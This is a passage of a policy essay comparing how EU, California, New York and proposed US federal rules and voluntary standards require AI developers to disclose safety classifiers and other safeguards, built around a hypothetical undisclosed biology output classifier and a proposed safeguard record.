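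In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further information. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many safety incidents had occurred, how they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

A formal request for information puts more pressure on a developer than the model report does. Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The wording about incomplete information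 appears in the clause on requests, so it most clearly covers answers to the Commission's questions. To fine a developer for a gap in a report it sent unprompted, the Commission would probably have to show that the developer had broken one of the Act's main duties.

The Commission may also get more time to find such gaps. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which each of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year limit on imposing fines, up to a total of ten years. The extra time would help with cases about omitted safeguards, which might come to light only years later, when an employee leaves or an incident prompts a search of old records.

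Otherwise the system depends heavily on what developers choose to declare. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers object that the most demanding duties rest on self-declaration. They want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, including their evaluation results. Their concern is reasonable, because a regulator that can impose a billion-euro fine still needs a way to discover that a developer has left information out.

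### California

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives an overview. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. As training becomes more efficient, a very capable model could stay below the computing threshold and fall outside the law.

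A large developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risk, applies safeguards in response, and uses outside parties to check them. It must follow that framework and review it every year. When it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of any outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a system card containing this information is enough.

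California doesn't require developers to list their safeguards, compare risk with and without them, or state which ones were on during a test. A developer that promises output classifiers in its framework would have to mention them among the steps it took. One that promises only "appropriate mitigations" could say much less in its reports, which gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

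The state gets somewhat more information than the public about models that a company uses internally. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but lawmakers made the summaries confidential instead, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

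California law allows developers to redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. A developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, so readers at least know that something is missing. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules are stricter than the European Code's rules for public summaries.

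The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers added this exemption late, and at the same time cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is a small sum for a large developer, and the embarrassment would probably do it more harm than the fine.

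Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that, unlike earlier proposals, the final law doesn't require third-party audits. The law protects some employees who report dangers, but late amendments removed contractors from that protection. Contractors can be well placed to notice a missing filter, as the unfiltered contractor conversations at Anthropic suggest. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature described the aim as greater transparency and acknowledged that collective safety would also depend in part on the developers.

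### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law, so it also relies on published frameworks and reports instead of a full list of safeguards. It is stricter in that developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. That office could matter more than the wording of the law, because financial supervisors are used to asking for evidence that controls work.

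*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three federal proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would be an obvious time for the regulator to ask for a list of safeguards.

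The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could check whether a classifier was running. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so developers will probably have to deal with the state rules for some time whether or not any of them passes.

### One missing classifier

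Suppose a developer releases a model with refusal training, an input classifier and an output classifier for biology. It describes the first two but forgets to mention the third. It also reports a biology score from a test in which the output classifier blocked 10% of the answers, again without mentioning that classifier. These are two omissions, one from the list of safeguards and one from the description of the test.

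| Regime | Classifier missing from the list | Classifier missing from the test description | Would the regulator notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, signatory of the Code | Breaks the Code | Breaks the Code | Possibly, from test samples or by asking |
| EU, non-signatory | Depends on what the AI Office has requested | Depends on what the AI Office has requested | Unlikely without a request |
| California | Probably not a breach, unless the framework promised the classifier | Possibly a misleading statement about risk | Unlikely |
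| New York, from January 2027 | Probably the same as in California | Probably the same as in California | Unlikely at first |

The European rules are clearest for a developer that has signed the Code, because the Code covers "all safety mitigations implemented" and how the developer ran each test. A developer that broke the Code could no longer cite it as evidence that it complies with the Act, though it wouldn't automatically have broken the Act. If the AI Office had asked about safeguards and received the same incomplete list, it could consider a fine directly.

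The five random samples give the AI Office a modest chance of noticing without help. If the classifier blocked 10% of answers, the chance that at least one of five samples contains a block is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

The Office can ask for more samples, and 50 would raise the chance above 99%. An answer that breaks off halfway would look odd next to a description that mentions only refusals and an input classifier. A blank answer might be mistaken for a software fault. If the developer had run the test with the classifier off, the samples would contain no trace of it.

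A serious incident could expose the omission too. Signatories have to report the incident's causes, including any safeguard that failed or that someone bypassed, and the first report is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. A person with inside knowledge could also expose the omission. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. Such a company might see answers cut off in its own software long before a regulator noticed.

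In California, the case depends on whether the biology score was misleading. A developer that wrote "the model scored 20%" and let readers conclude that the model lacked dangerous knowledge has arguably misled them about catastrophic risk. Its lawyers would reply that the number was accurate and that forgetting the classifier was an honest mistake. That defense might succeed for a genuine oversight, but it would be much harder to make if the test team had a log full of blocks. The omission from the list is even harder to challenge than the score, because it makes the product look less protected than it is, and the law mainly targets companies that make their models look safer.

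### Voluntary standards

Voluntary standards can be more precise than laws because they don't have to be negotiated through a legislature. But the older ones offer little help with frontier models. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that existing international standards for AI risk management mostly address systems built for one purpose. They also find that companies have adopted model cards and system cards unevenly.

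STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations in model reports that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025, is much closer to what an evaluator needs. Its first version covers chemical and biological tests. They developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and it includes a three-page template. Under the standard, developers should state, among other things, which version of the model they tested, how it relates to the released one, and which safeguards were active during the test or how the testers got around them. That would have fixed the second omission in the example. But STREAM covers only capability tests, so a developer could follow it fully and publish almost nothing about how well its classifiers withstand attack.

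The Frontier Model Forum's report on mitigations deals mainly with the safeguards themselves. It describes how member companies test safeguards one at a time to find weak components, and together to see how the whole system behaves in realistic conditions. They also consider how easily someone could get around a safeguard, and whether others would still work if it failed. The report is useful for deciding what evidence to collect, but a company can belong to the Forum without publishing any of the results.

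METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that developers can adapt for their own frameworks. METR based it mainly on the EU Code, and its November 2025 revision also draws on California's law. The template's main contribution is to tie particular safeguards to particular levels of ability. Before releasing a model that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, for example, the developer would restrict the dangerous abilities to customers whose identities it had verified, and could send everyone else's requests on those subjects to a weaker model. It would also need robust input and output filters, and would have to verify that thousands of hours of attacks couldn't produce a universal jailbreak.

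A developer that adopted this wording in California would have trouble leaving the output filter out of its transparency report, because it would have promised to use one. METR says that the safeguards in the template are examples and may not be sufficient. But even an inadequate promise, if it is specific, is more useful to an outsider than a promise of "appropriate mitigations", because the outsider can see what to check.

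### A system spec and a pledge

None of these standards directly addresses silent safeguards. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from a contradiction in the Fable 5 case. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how it wants the model to behave, Anthropic promises that Claude will help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. The silent safeguard made the product do the opposite, even though Anthropic hadn't changed the constitution or what it was training the model to be.

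Forethought therefore proposes that developers write a "system spec" describing how the whole system should behave, including everything that acts on the model while it runs. More simply, a developer could declare that its existing constitution applies to the product as well as the model. Either would give outsiders a standard for judging the product. If the constitution covers only training, a company can add a classifier that changes the model's answers and still claim to comply with it.

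The second proposal is a public pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. Forethought worries that the same technique could be used well beyond AI research, to make an honest model less honest on one sensitive subject or to favour a company or government. It could affect only one political party or even one person. Governments might also press a company that had built such interventions to use them for their own purposes. If the company had made the pledge, an employee who discovered an undisclosed intervention could report a clear breach.

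A pledge against *undisclosed* interventions, read literally, wouldn't have covered Fable 5, because Anthropic disclosed its silent safeguard in the system card. Forethought anticipates this by adding that disclosures must be prominent, and not placed in a previously unknown section of a model card. The pledge's effectiveness depends mostly on that condition, which is also the hardest part to define. A stricter pledge would promise a notice each time a safeguard changes an answer. Compliance would be much easier to check, but developers who accept Anthropic's original security argument would be less willing to sign.

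Forethought itself calls the protection from such pledges rather weak and expects outside verification to replace them. The pledges still seem worth having because they place very little burden on an honest developer.

### The fields of a safeguard record

Together, these laws and standards supply most of the fields for a short record of each safeguard, though no single one covers everything an outsider needs. Below is an invented entry for the missing output classifier.

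| Field | Example entry | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Output classifier for biology. Stops the answer and shows the user a notice. | EU Code for the safeguard, Forethought for the notice |
| Scope | On in the app and the API. Off for vetted biologists. | EU Code |
| Version and dates | Version 3, running since 4 August. Off for six hours on 19 August. | EU Code for versions and dates of changes |
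| On or off in each test | On for the general biology test. Off for the virology test. | STREAM |
| Block rate | Blocked 20 of 200 answers in the general biology test. | EU Code, indirectly |
| False positives | Blocked 2% of 5,000 harmless biology questions. | None directly |
| Test evidence | Missed 3% of dangerous answers alone, and 1% together with the input classifier. No universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours of attacks. | Frontier Model Forum, METR |
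| Known limits | Less reliable in some languages. Doesn't check images. | EU Code |

Support is weakest for the two fields that evaluators would use most often, the block rate and the false-positive rate. The Code requires enough information about tests that a developer would naturally include a block rate, but it doesn't name one. Samwald and colleagues encourage safeguards that preserve beneficial abilities, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that safeguards can make a product less useful, but neither requires a developer to report how many harmless requests a classifier blocks. Evaluators can use that figure to judge how likely a harmless-looking benchmark is to trigger the classifier, though regulators may not see it as a safety matter.

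Developers also have little obligation to publish outages like the one on 19 August. The Code covers changes to the report, and a classifier failure that lasts an afternoon doesn't necessarily lead to one. A type 2 SOC 2 report would be a better model for this field.

A developer could fill in such a record from information it should already have, and most of the entry is safe to publish. The last row is the exception because "less reliable in some languages" is a useful hint for an attacker. The developer could instead write in the public copy that it has found two limits and described them to the AI Office.
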